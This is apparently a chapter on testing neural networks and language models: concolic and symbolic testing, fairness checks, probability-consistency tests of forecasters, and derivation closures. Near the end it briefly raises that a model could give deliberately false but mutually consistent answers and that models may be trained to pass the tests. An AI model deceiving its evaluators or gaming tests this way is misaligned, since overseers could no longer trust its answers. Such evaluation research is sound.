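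The new image can differ from the photograph everywhere, so either the missing lines or the repainting may have changed the prediction. A tester could separate the two by also repainting the scene from the unedited map. If the prediction changes just as much, the missing lines were not the cause. RMT compares the repainted image with the original photograph, so VGG16's 42% for trees is hard to interpret. The other two networks' predictions hardly changed on the same images, so any disturbance from repainting did not affect every network.

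A later method drops the seed photograph altogether. Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, start from a written requirement with a *precondition*, which describes the scene, and a *postcondition*, which limits the output. One example is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the driving model must not accelerate. Existing images serve only to train the generator:

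1. A program describes each training image in fixed terms, such as "in the same lane".
2. The researchers adapt Flux, an image generator, using the images that meet the precondition.
3. Flux generates new images from the text of the precondition.
4. The driving model processes each one, and any output above zero acceleration counts as a failure.

The adaptation matters. Without it, Flux produced some scenes with cars driving the wrong way and the camera at a different height.

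An image generator gives a weaker guarantee than an explicit rule. A program that pastes a car at chosen coordinates fixes its position, but a generator working from a description may put the car in the next lane. A correct model can then appear to fail the test. Mozumder and colleagues report that the generated images "frequently" meet the precondition, which is a weaker claim than soundness.

The researchers make the requirement weaker than the law it is based on, to leave a safety margin. Virginia law forbids following too closely, and drivers judge a safe distance by keeping a gap of two to four seconds. The requirement applies only when the car ahead is within 10 metres, and it forbids accelerating but does not require braking. At 50 km/h, a two-second gap is about 28 metres, so accelerating is still a fault even if the generator places the car 15 metres away.

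But the margin disappears at low speed. At 18 km/h, a car travels exactly 10 metres in two seconds, and at lower speeds the legal gap is shorter. In a queue that has started to move, a driver 9 metres behind the next car can safely speed up. A single image doesn't show how fast either car is going, so the requirement also needs a condition on speed.

### Switching a single unit

Constraints can also come from the network under test. Many networks are made of *rectified linear units*, which compute a weighted sum and replace negative results with 0. Take a unit with two inputs:

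max(0, 2*a* − *b* + 1).

For the seed (1, 1), the sum is 2, so the unit is active. To find an input that makes it inactive, the tester asks a solver for values that satisfy

2*a* − *b* + 1 ≤ 0.

One answer is (0, 1), where the sum is 0. The tester can also ask for the answer closest to the seed. If distance is the larger of the changes to the two inputs, the solver lowers *a* and raises *b* by the same amount, which reduces the sum by three times that amount. A change of 2/3 is enough, which gives (1/3, 5/3).

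In software testing, *symbolic execution* treats a program's inputs as unknowns and records the condition at each branch. Together, these conditions form a *path condition*, which describes all inputs that follow the same route through the program. A rectified linear unit works like an "if" statement with two branches, so a network that uses these units has path conditions too.

Suppose a second unit computes max(0, *a* + *b* − 3), and a third, in the next layer, adds the outputs of the first two and computes max(0, sum − 3). For the seed (1, 1), only the first unit is active. The path condition is:

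- first unit active: 2*a* − *b* + 1 > 0
- second unit inactive: *a* + *b* − 3 ≤ 0
- third unit inactive: (2*a* − *b* + 1) + 0 − 3 ≤ 0, or 2*a* − *b* − 2 ≤ 0

To activate the third unit, the tester keeps the first two conditions and reverses the last to 2*a* − *b* − 2 > 0. The input (1.5, 0.5) satisfies all three. Once the tester fixes which units are active, every condition is linear in *a* and *b*, so solvers can handle them quickly.

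The difficulty is that each unit can be active or inactive, so *n* units have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is 1,024 for 10 units and more than a billion for 30. Some patterns are impossible. For example, no input can activate max(0, *a* − 1) without also activating max(0, *a*). If the network takes only two input values, 30 units in a single layer can form at most 466 patterns. But an image has hundreds or thousands of values, so all the billion patterns may be possible, too many for a tester to solve for individually.

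### Choosing which patterns to solve

Testers get round this by starting from a real input and changing a small part of its pattern. The technique is called *concolic* testing, from "concrete" and "symbolic", because it alternates between running actual inputs and solving constraints. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, built a tool called DeepConcolic that works like this:

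1. Run the existing test images and list the units that none of them activates.
2. Choose one of these units and the image that comes closest to activating it.
3. Write constraints that keep every unit in the earlier layers as it was and activate the chosen one. Later units can't affect it, so leave them free.
4. Find the solution with the smallest maximum change to any pixel.
5. Keep the new image if it is close enough to one with a known label, and repeat.

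From a single seed input, DeepConcolic activated 97.6% of the units in a network for handwritten digits and 85.0% in one for small colour photographs. DeepXplore, which follows gradients, reached 81–83% for digits and 78–83% for photographs. DeepXplore finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic had a time limit of 12 hours.

The solver guarantees that the new image activates the chosen unit, but it doesn't determine what the image shows. In the logic puzzles the solver's result was the correct answer, whereas here the label still comes from the nearest labelled image. Sun and colleagues let each pixel differ by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is close to the 0.4 at which Tramèr and colleagues changed which digit people read. Some of the network's apparent errors on digits could therefore be correct answers.

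Activating a unit also rarely exposed an error. In this experiment, 13.9% of the digit tests and 0.8% of the photograph tests changed the network's answer.

The share of units activated is a poor measure of how thoroughly a tester has examined a network. In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019) found that images of the digit 0 alone activated more than 90% of the units in each of ten digit-recognition networks.

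They proposed a stricter target based on pairs of units in neighbouring layers. To cover a pair, the tester needs two inputs between which the later unit switches and the earlier unit is the only one in its layer to switch. Coverage of these pairs rose steadily as they added images of more digits, unlike coverage under the simpler measure.

These ten networks had between 152 and 378 hidden units. Solving one set of constraints took less than a second, but testing a network can require solving many sets. The largest network had about 23,000 pairs of units in neighbouring hidden layers, and trying each pair once would take roughly four and a half hours at the published solving times.

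### One pixel at a time

*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepCheck, which treats one or two pixels of a seed image as unknowns and keeps the rest fixed. The solver Z3 then looks for pixel values that satisfy three sets of constraints: every hidden unit stays active or inactive as it was for the seed, some wrong label gets the highest score, and the pixel values stay within the allowed range.

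With the pattern of active hidden units fixed, each score is a linear formula in the pixel values, and each pixel's coefficient is the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel. The solver therefore uses the same gradients as a gradient-based attack, but its constraints also mark where the formula stops applying. Suppose the score for "3" leads the score for "8" by 0.5, and each unit of brightness added to one pixel reduces the lead by 0.8. By this formula, the brightness must rise by more than 0.625 to change the answer. If a hidden unit switches at a rise of 0.4, the solver will find no solution in this pattern. The answer may still change beyond that point, so a failed search does not prove that brightening the pixel can't change it.

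Gopinath and colleagues tried this on ten images, one of each digit, and a network with 784 inputs and four layers of ten units. Every image had at least one pixel that could change the network's answer. The images of 2, 3 and 6 had exactly one, while the image of 7 had 47. To save time, they ranked the pixels by coefficient times brightness, and the first successful pixel was always among the top 21.

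These labels are more likely to be correct than DeepConcolic's, because changing one pixel rarely changes which digit people see. However, a test on ten training images and a network with 92% accuracy shows only that the method can work. Even with one unknown pixel, the constraints can be hard for a solver because the formulas are long.

### Larger networks

Solving becomes impractical as networks grow. For VGG16, an image classifier with millions of units, the 2019 paper by Sun and colleagues replaced the solver with a gradient-based search. The search can handle large networks and units other than rectified linear ones, but it may miss a valid input. The solver finds an input whenever one satisfies its constraints, but it can also miss inputs that need a different pattern in the earlier layers.

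According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), concolic methods still aim mainly to activate particular units, which limits them because unit activations are a shallow description of what a network does. Language models present a further obstacle because they multiply together values computed from the input, so fixing which units are active would not make the constraints linear.

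### Loan applicants who differ in one respect

Tables suit solvers better than images do, because a row may have only a few dozen values and each one has a meaning. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines discrimination as different decisions for two inputs that differ only in specified attributes, such as gender or race. A tester can check a loan model for this by copying an application, changing one of those attributes and comparing the two decisions, without knowing whether the applicant should get the loan.

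The hard part is finding applicants for whom the attribute matters. Suppose a lender's model follows these rules, with amounts in thousands:

- If income is 40 or more, approve.
- If income is below 40 and debt is 5 or more, refuse.
- If income is below 40 and debt is below 5, approve men and refuse women.

The seed is a woman with an income of 50 and a debt of 8. The model approves her and would also approve a man with the same figures. Her path through the model has one condition, "income ≥ 40". The tester reverses it, and the solver returns an income of 39 with the same debt. The model refuses both a woman and a man with these figures. The new path has two conditions, "income < 40" and "debt ≥ 5". The tester keeps the first and reverses the second, and the solver returns an income of 39 and a debt of 4. With these figures, the model approves the man but refuses the woman.

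If few applicants fall under the third rule, random testing could easily miss them, just as it can miss the rare hard variants of a template.

In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues proposed using a solver to reach new decision paths in this way. A neural network has no readable list of rules, but the tester can treat the pattern of active units as the path. Without access to the units, the tester can fit a small set of rules to the network's decisions near the seed and take the conditions from those rules. The fitted rules only approximate the network, so the tester has to run each pair through the real network before counting it as a failure.

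One pair with different decisions proves that the attribute can affect the outcome, but not how often it does. To estimate how often, the tester needs to know how many real applicants resemble the pair. Passing every such test doesn't prove that a model is fair either. A model that ignores the "sex" entry would pass tests that change only that entry, but it could still penalise career breaks, which are more common among women.

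### Keeping a record possible

A solver satisfies only the constraints it receives, so it can return a record that no real person could have. Suppose an application lists a salary of 34, a pension of 5, other income of 2 and a total of 41. To get the total below the threshold of 40, the solver could change it to 39 and leave the parts unchanged, even though they still add up to 41.

Gradient-based changes have the same problem. If a step of size 1 raises the salary and the pension but lowers the other income and the total, the parts add up to 42 while the total is 40.

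The tester prevents this by adding *domain constraints*, which describe what makes a record possible:

- total = salary + pension + other income
- salary, pension and other income ≥ 0
- years employed ≤ age − 16, if nobody can start work before 16
- number of children is a whole number
- exactly one of "renting", "owner" and "other housing" equals 1, and the rest equal 0

With the first constraint, the solver can lower the salary to 32 and the total to 39, and the record adds up. Requiring whole numbers and categories slows the solver because it can no longer change those values continuously.

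Domain constraints can be wrong. If a lender rounds each amount separately, two payments of 10.4 appear as 10 and 10, but their total of 20.8 appears as 21. A constraint requiring the total to equal the sum of the payments would reject this genuine record. Checking the constraints against the existing data first takes little effort, and if a real applicant's record violates one, either the constraint or the record is wrong.

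They can also conflict with a fairness test. If a table records both sex and pregnancy, changing only the sex of a pregnant applicant produces a record that the lender would probably reject as a mistake. The tester can leave such applicants out or change both entries. But if changing both entries changes the decision, either one could be the cause.

A record that meets every constraint may still be unlikely. For example, a 19-year-old with three years of work experience and a salary of 900,000 breaks none of the constraints above. Testers can limit such records by asking the solver for the solution closest to a real applicant's record, as DeepConcolic does with images.

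The equivalent constraints for images are much harder to write than the one-line condition that a total must equal the sum of its parts. A formula can keep pixel values between 0 and 1, but almost any random noise satisfies it. Mozumder and colleagues point out that even "in the same lane" would have to cover worn paint, curves, shadows and every type of lane marking. They use a generator because nobody can write that condition in terms of pixels.

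## Testing answers against one another when the truth is unknown

A tester can compare a lender's decisions on two applications without knowing who should get the loan. The same approach works for questions that nobody can answer yet, such as who will win an election in 2028. The tester derives related questions, asks a model all of them, and checks whether the answers are consistent. This consistency check uses a metamorphic relation in which neither the seed nor the derived input has a label.

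### What the laws of probability require

Let A be "the governing party wins the next election" and B be "unemployment is below 5% on election day". Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 60% and B a probability of 70%. Nobody knows whether these are good forecasts, but they limit the answers to other questions:

| Derived question | Law | Allowed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Not A | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 40% |
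| A and B | max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) | 30% to 60% |
| A or B (or both) | max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)) | 70% to 100% |

The answers for "A and B" and "A or B" must also add up to P(A) + P(B), which is 130%. If the forecaster gives 45% for "A and B", it must give 85% for "A or B".

Suppose a forecaster gives 60% for A but 50% for "not A". If these probabilities are fair prices, the forecaster should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if A happens, and 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. A trader sells the forecaster both bets for $1.10. Exactly one bet wins, so the trader pays out $1 and keeps 10 cents whatever happens. If the two prices had added up to less than $1, the trader would have bought both bets instead.

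*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing language models with a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. The theorem states that a set of bets with a guaranteed profit, called a *Dutch book*, exists exactly when no probability distribution fits all the model's answers. Searching for a Dutch book therefore checks everything that the laws of probability require of those answers.

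The test shows the minimum size of the error, but not which answer is wrong. Suppose one answer implies a probability of 50% for A and the other implies 60%. If the right probability is 55%, both answers are off by 5 points, and at any other value one of them is off by more.

### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested models this way in three fields. The first was chess, where the best programs play far better than people, so a person can't reliably judge the scores they give positions. But even a beginner can see that some changes to a position don't affect its value.

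Leela Chess Zero, the main program tested, scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The table shows how often its score changed when it should have stayed the same, after allowing for whose turn it was.

| Change | Positions | Moved by over 0.1 | Moved by over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board with no pawns or castling | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
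| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Exchange White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

For three of these changes, the rules of chess guarantee that the value stays the same, so any large difference is an error. Playing the recommended move carries no such guarantee, because the move may be bad, but recommending a bad move is also a fault. The researchers found a clear case in a master-level game. Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then gave Black no chance once the move had been played. The move had allowed White to force checkmate.

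The researchers used almost completely deterministic settings, so random variation does not explain the differences. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the recommended-move failures above 0.25 from 0.2% to 0.03%. Stockfish, a second program, also failed all four tests.

Later work suggests that many such failures come from stopping the search too early. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Martin and colleagues replicated a separate set of Stockfish tests. In the original tests, Stockfish searched only ten moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. It became much more consistent when it searched deeper, and for each position the differences disappeared beyond a certain depth.

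Hu and colleagues then tested six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found much larger failures. They rotated 500 pawnless positions by 180 degrees, and no model's scores for the original and rotated positions were within three pawns of each other in more than 10.6% of the pairs. The models often wrongly labelled the rotated positions illegal. In 223 pairs, the rotation also removed the right to castle, so the two positions were not exactly equivalent. But every model also failed on at least 224 of the other 277 pairs.

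Fluri and colleagues wrote 380 sets of forecasting questions, with 1,220 versions in total, and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on them. They count a violation as "strong" if it scores above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Sets | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording does not change the forecast | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for successive years move in the only possible direction | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
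| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third rule applies to quantities such as the men's 100-metre record, which can only fall. The high rates for the last rule come partly from the scoring, which takes the square root of the difference between the two sides. If the sides are 0.30 and 0.35, the score is 0.22, a strong violation. The same gap in the negation test scores only 0.05. Both models are from 2023, so these rates are out of date.

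The legal tests used two models. One predicted whether a case before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. When the researchers reworded the fact that most influenced its prediction, the model reversed half of its "no violation" predictions, but only 7% of its "violation" predictions. The other model, GPT-3.5, decided whether 1,560 suspects should get bail. In 78 cases (5%), it first refused bail, then granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

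### Building sets of linked questions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated the forecasting tests and extended them to ten rules. The process works like this:

1. Collect base questions. The researchers took 242 from two forecasting websites and used 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. The answers were known by the time of the study but not when the tested models were trained.
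2. For rules that combine several questions, have a model rate how relevant the questions are to one another and keep the best combinations. This avoids questions such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice production grows.
3. Have GPT-4o write the derived questions, including the detailed terms for deciding the answer.
4. Have a model reject any set whose questions are not linked as intended.
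5. Ask the forecaster each question separately.

The detailed terms determine whether the rule is sound. One of the paper's example questions is whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but its terms count any landing up to 31 December 2030. If a tester wrote the opposite question from the title alone, a landing in June 2030 would make the answer to both questions "yes". A forecaster could then correctly give probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

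### Measuring inconsistency as a trader's profit

In the example with the two bets, the prices are fixed, so the trader could repeat the trade for unlimited profit. Paleka and colleagues instead imagine a market in which trading moves the price. A trader who moves an event's price from *p* to *p′* gains log *p′* − log *p* if the event happens, and log(1 − *p′*) − log(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. The inconsistency score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. If a forecaster gives *a* for A and *b* for "not A", the score is

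V = −2 log(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

If the forecasts are 60% for an event and 50% for its opposite, the trader moves the prices to about 55% and 45% and gains 0.01 whether or not the event happens. If they are 50% and 51%, the trader gains only 0.0001, so small inconsistencies barely affect the score.

The score is also higher when forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 89% for A and 1% for "not A" add up to 90%, and forecasts of 60% and 50% add up to 110%. Both totals are ten points from 100%, but the first pair scores higher, at 0.057. Its forecast for A implies an 11% chance that A won't happen, which is eleven times the 1% forecast for "not A".

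The researchers counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. On questions from the forecasting websites, o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation tests and 24% of the "A and B" tests. The "A and B" rule allows a range of answers, so it is easier to satisfy.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Once the outcomes were known, the researchers compared consistency with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Forecasters with more violations tended to have higher (worse) Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions.

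The best single predictor was the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B), with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. Negation was unreliable, at 0.60 and −0.36. The exact figures are uncertain because the study covered only eight models, some with more than one style of prompt. Stronger models also tend to be better at both tasks. Error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with the Brier scores too, though less strongly (0.55 and 0.38).

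Part of the link between consistency and accuracy is automatic. If a forecaster gives A a 60% chance and not-A a 50% chance, changing these to 55% and 45% reduces the total squared error by 0.005 whether or not A happens. An inconsistent forecaster therefore always loses some accuracy, but in this case very little.

### Newer forecasters

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about the next day's movement in a stock's price. They put 14 linked questions to each model, one at a time, and calculated the guaranteed profit per dollar staked that a bettor could make from inconsistencies in its answers. For forecasts of 60% and 50%, this would be 5 cents. The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2.

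Models with more consistent forecasts were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216, and most differences between pairs of models were not statistically significant, so the ranking by accuracy is uncertain. The training data for some of the models may also have included the outcomes.

GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly consistent when it answered all 14 questions together. When it answered them separately, irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made it less consistent. It gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so randomness was not the main cause of its inconsistency.

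Results also vary between rules. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never gave "A and B" a higher probability than A. But in 29.2% of another set of items, its forecasts moved the wrong way as the size of some factor changed. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model to forecast more accurately and ran Paleka and colleagues' tests on it. The average inconsistency score fell by 15%, but the score for negation rose by 46%.

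The measured inconsistency also depends on how testers obtain the probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far a model's probabilities for a question and its opposite were from adding up to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities in words and 0.293 when testers calculated them from its first token.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried to repair the forecasts of GPT-5.1 with access to web search. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically missed 100% by about 22 points. The researchers compared several repairs:

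| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "not", "exactly one of" rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model reads the reasoning behind all the linked forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Move to the nearest consistent set of probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two repairs both made the forecasts perfectly consistent, but one made them slightly more accurate and the other made them less accurate. The repair that produced the most accurate forecasts left some inconsistency.

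### A forecaster that always answers 50%

The main objection to these tests is that a forecaster can pass many of them without knowing anything. Suppose it answers 50% to every question:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not A | 50% + 50% = 100% | Pass |
| A and B | 50% is between 0% and 50% | Pass |
| A or B | 50% is between 50% and 100% | Pass |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 50% × 50% = 25%, not 50% | Fail |
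| P(A) + P(B but not A) = P(A or B) | 50% + 50% = 100%, not 50% | Fail |

This forecaster satisfies seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten rules. Checking the other three would expose it, but a slightly more careful forecaster could satisfy those too by treating unrelated events as separate tosses of a fair coin. It would answer 50% for A, 50% for B, 25% for both and 75% for at least one. These answers are consistent with the laws of probability but contain no information about the world.

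A consistent forecaster can do even worse than one that always answers 50%. Andrews and Sarkar describe one that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No trader can make a guaranteed profit by betting against it, because its answers describe a possible outcome. A forecaster that tossed a coin to call each event "certain" or "impossible" would have an expected Brier score of 0.5, twice as bad as the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

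As with any metamorphic relation, a violation proves that the forecaster made an error, but a pass is only weak evidence that its answers are right. Passing many different rules is stronger evidence, though a forecaster can be consistent on all of them and still be wrong. Where some outcomes are known, a tester can check accuracy separately, which would show that a forecaster that always answers 50% is uninformative.

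### When people cannot check the answers

For some questions, the tester has no known outcomes to check answers against. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 tests from questions that will be settled by 2028, and Andrews and Sarkar found inconsistent forecasts about stock movements ten years ahead. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) argues that without known answers, a tester can establish only consistency. If two answers are inconsistent, that is a reason to investigate before acting on either one.

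Comparing answers with one another misses errors that affect every version of a question in the same way. A chess program that greatly overvalued knights would still give a position and its rotation the same score. A model could also give deliberately false answers that are consistent with one another, although Fluri and colleagues suggest that this may be harder than telling the truth.

Random sampling finds fewer violations as models improve. Fluri and colleagues therefore tried a search that repeatedly altered the chess positions with the largest violations. With Leela set to four times its usual amount of search, this method found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% for random sampling.

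Developers may also train models to pass the tests, which would make a pass less informative. But consistency on one rule may not carry over to others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations from rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues found that adjusting forecasts to satisfy one rule did not reliably improve either their accuracy or their consistency on other rules. Testers can therefore keep some rules out of training and use them to check whether a model has become more consistent in general.

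## Which inputs derivation can and cannot produce

The *closure* of a set of seeds under a set of rules contains the seeds and everything a tester can make from them by applying the rules any number of times. Wu and colleagues used the closure of a set of facts to define proper unlearning, and the same idea applies to sentences, programs and images. The rules cannot produce an input outside the closure.

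### A closure worked out by hand

Take three facts as seeds: the Louvre is in Paris, Paris is in France, and France is in Europe. There are two rules:

- **Transitivity:** if X is in Y and Y is in Z, then X is in Z.
- **Inverse:** if X is in Y, then Y contains X.

In each round, the tester applies both rules to everything found so far.

| Round | New statements | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | The three facts | 3 |
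| 1 | The Louvre is in France; Paris is in Europe; Paris contains the Louvre; France contains Paris; Europe contains France | 8 |
| 2 | The Louvre is in Europe; France contains the Louvre; Europe contains Paris | 11 |
| 3 | Europe contains the Louvre | 12 |

A fourth round adds nothing, so the closure has 12 statements. In symbols, let S be the seeds and F(C) everything that one application of a rule produces from a set C. Then

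C₀ = S, Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ ∪ F(Cₖ),

and the closure is C₀ ∪ C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ …

Closures grow quickly. A chain of 100 facts, each stating that one place is inside the next, gives 5,050 true statements of the form "X is in Y". But these statements are not independent tests. The 50th fact in the chain is part of the derivation of 2,550 of them, so a single wrong seed could spoil half the test set.

A new seed can also expose a fault in the existing ones. If the tester adds "French Guiana is in France", the same rules derive "French Guiana is in Europe", which is false because French Guiana is in South America. "France is in Europe" is acceptable as a standalone statement, but applying transitivity to it is reliable only if every part of France is in Europe.

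### Large changes with known answers

Changing one word turns "Paris is in France" into either "Paris is in Europe", which is true, or "Paris is in Italy", which is false. The closure contains the true statement, so the tester knows its label. With longer chains, the tester can also choose how many facts a question requires, for example by asking about two places 20 steps apart.

In images, derivation can produce inputs that are far from the seed, measured pixel by pixel. Suppose a row of four pixels has the brightness values 0, 0, 1, 1. Moving the row one pixel to the right and filling the gap with black gives 0, 0, 0, 1. The third pixel has changed by 1, the largest change possible, though a person would barely notice the shift. Gradient-based attacks usually work within a much smaller limit, such as the 8/255 (about 0.03) per pixel that *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) allows. The third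 pixel's change is about 32 times that limit, so an attack restricted to it can't produce the shifted row.

Repeating the rule can make the label wrong. Shifting the row left and right any number of times produces eight different rows, and one of them is 0, 0, 0, 0, an empty picture. "Shift by one pixel" is therefore sound only with a condition, such as that the whole object stays in the frame. Small error rates also build up. If a rewrite gives a wrong label in 1% of cases, and the errors are independent, a chain of 20 rewrites has an 18% chance of including at least one error.

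Derivation can also produce inputs whose answer should differ from the seed's. Unlike tests that copy the seed's label, these can catch a model that ignores the word "not".

### Inputs that the rules cannot reach

A tester can prove that an input is out of reach by finding a property that every seed has, no rule removes, and the input lacks. For example, shifting never creates grey pixels or increases the number of white ones, so no sequence of shifts turns 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 1, 1.

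The vocabulary is limited in the same way, because transitivity and the inverse rule only rearrange names already in the facts. All 12 statements are therefore about the Louvre, Paris, France and Europe, and a model with no information about Lisbon could pass every test. LAVA could not produce rules about "someone" for the same reason. To widen the closure, somebody has to think of new seeds or rules to add.

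Rules about a scene, such as "add a pedestrian", also leave out fine pixel patterns like the slight variations in brightness that a camera sensor produces. A tester can write a rule that adds random noise, but the noise will almost never match the pattern most harmful to a particular network. In a linear model with 150,000 inputs and weights of equal size, random noise would match the effect of a gradient-based step of the same size only if the noise's effect were √150,000, or about 387, standard deviations from the average.

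A tester can still combine gradients with rules, as DAMP does when it renames variables.

Finally, the rules may produce an input without determining its label. The four places allow 16 statements of the form "X is in Y". Six are in the closure, and the two rules give no label for the other ten, including "Europe is in Paris". If the tester adds a rule that nothing is inside a place it contains, six of the ten become false. The remaining four, such as "Paris is in Paris", are still unlabeled. A tester can compare a model's answers to unlabeled statements with one another, but a model that always answers 50% would pass many of those checks.

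### Why no rules produce every equivalent program

For programs, some gaps will remain however many rules testers write. Suppose somebody had a set of rewrite rules that were all sound, that a computer could apply, and that could turn any program into every program equivalent to it. These steps lead to a contradiction:

1. Take a program, Loop, that runs forever and does nothing else.
2. Apply the rules to Loop once, then twice, then three times and so on. This produces a growing list, and every program equivalent to Loop eventually appears on it.
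3. Take any program Q that needs no input. Write a new program, Q′, that runs Q without showing any of its output and then stops. If Q runs forever, Q′ is equivalent to Loop. If Q stops, Q′ is not.
4. Run Q and build the list at the same time. Either Q stops or Q′ appears on the list, so the computer always finds out whether Q stops.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can find this out for every Q. The supposed rules therefore cannot exist.

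Both conditions on the rules are necessary. The rule "replace any program with any other" reaches every equivalent program, but it is not sound. The rule "replace a program with any equivalent one" also reaches every equivalent program and is sound, but a computer has no general way to apply it.

The argument does not rule out any particular program, because if someone proves that two programs are equivalent, a tester can add a rule that turns one into the other. The argument also assumes unlimited memory. If a function takes two 32-bit numbers and always stops, a computer could compare it with another such function on all 2⁶⁴ inputs, though at a billion inputs a second this would take about 585 years.

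Practical sets of rules fall short much sooner. For whole-number prices, the function that adds up the prices above a limit has a one-line equivalent:

```python
def total_over(prices, limit):
    return sum(p for p in prices if p > limit)
```

Rules that rename variables, swap operands, convert loops or insert dead code don't introduce Python's built-in `sum`, so they will never produce this version. They are even less able to replace one sorting method with another, although programmers do this routinely.

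### Languages with complete rules

More limited languages can have complete sets of rules. In formulas made from "and", "or", "not" and true-or-false signals, a short list of laws can turn any formula into every equivalent one. For example:

1. Start with *p* or (not *p* and *q*).
2. Distribute the "or": (*p* or not *p*) and (*p* or *q*).
3. Replace "*p* or not *p*" with "true": true and (*p* or *q*).
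4. Drop "true": *p* or *q*.

The general proof uses a standard form, which lists every combination of signals that makes a formula true. The laws can turn any formula into its standard form, and equivalent formulas share the same one. Since the laws also work in reverse, the tester can turn a formula into its standard form and then into any equivalent formula. This can take a very large number of steps, because *n* signals have 2ⁿ combinations. Formulas that use only whole numbers, variables, addition, subtraction and multiplication also have a complete set of rules, since multiplying out the brackets and collecting terms gives a standard form.

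*First-order logic*, which adds phrases such as "every" and "there is", lies in between. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that a set of rules can derive everything that follows from given statements. But no program can always recognise when a conclusion does not follow. This limit affects test sets such as FOLIO, which include "unknown" as an answer. If a prover has found no proof after an hour, the conclusion may be undetermined, or its proof may be long. The tester can sometimes show that the conclusion does not follow by finding a situation in which all the statements are true and the conclusion is false.

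### Sampling from a learned model

Some generators learn to produce realistic inputs from a large collection of examples, without needing rules. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) used a generative adversarial network, in which one network turns lists of random numbers into images and another is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. They also trained a third network to map images back to such lists.

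Let G be the network that makes images, I the one that works backwards, and *f* the classifier under test. For a seed image *x*, the method looks for

x* = G(z*), where z* is the list closest to I(x) for which f(G(z*)) ≠ f(x).

The method tries 5,000 random lists close to I(x), then widens the search in small steps until the classifier's answer changes. It needs the classifier's answers but not its gradients.

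The results look more like natural variation than noise does. In one image, a handwritten 5 had a fainter vertical stroke, and the classifier read it as a 3. The method also works on text. It changed "People sitting in a dim restaurant eating" to "People sitting in a living room eating", and a translation system dropped "eating" when translating the new sentence into German. No rule described this change, and it exposed a real error, but someone who reads German had to recognise the error.

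The method doesn't guarantee that the original label still fits the changed image. To make a classifier change its answer from "church" to "tower", it sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and turned a tree into a tower. If the new image contains a tower, the classifier's new answer may be right.

*Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) used this uncertainty to generate test inputs. Its tool, SINVAD, uses a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. SINVAD searches over these lists for images that are hard for a classifier to label, such as a digit that could be a 4 or a 9. More than 500 people gave about 18,000 ratings of 800 images and found SINVAD's images more confusing than those from other methods.

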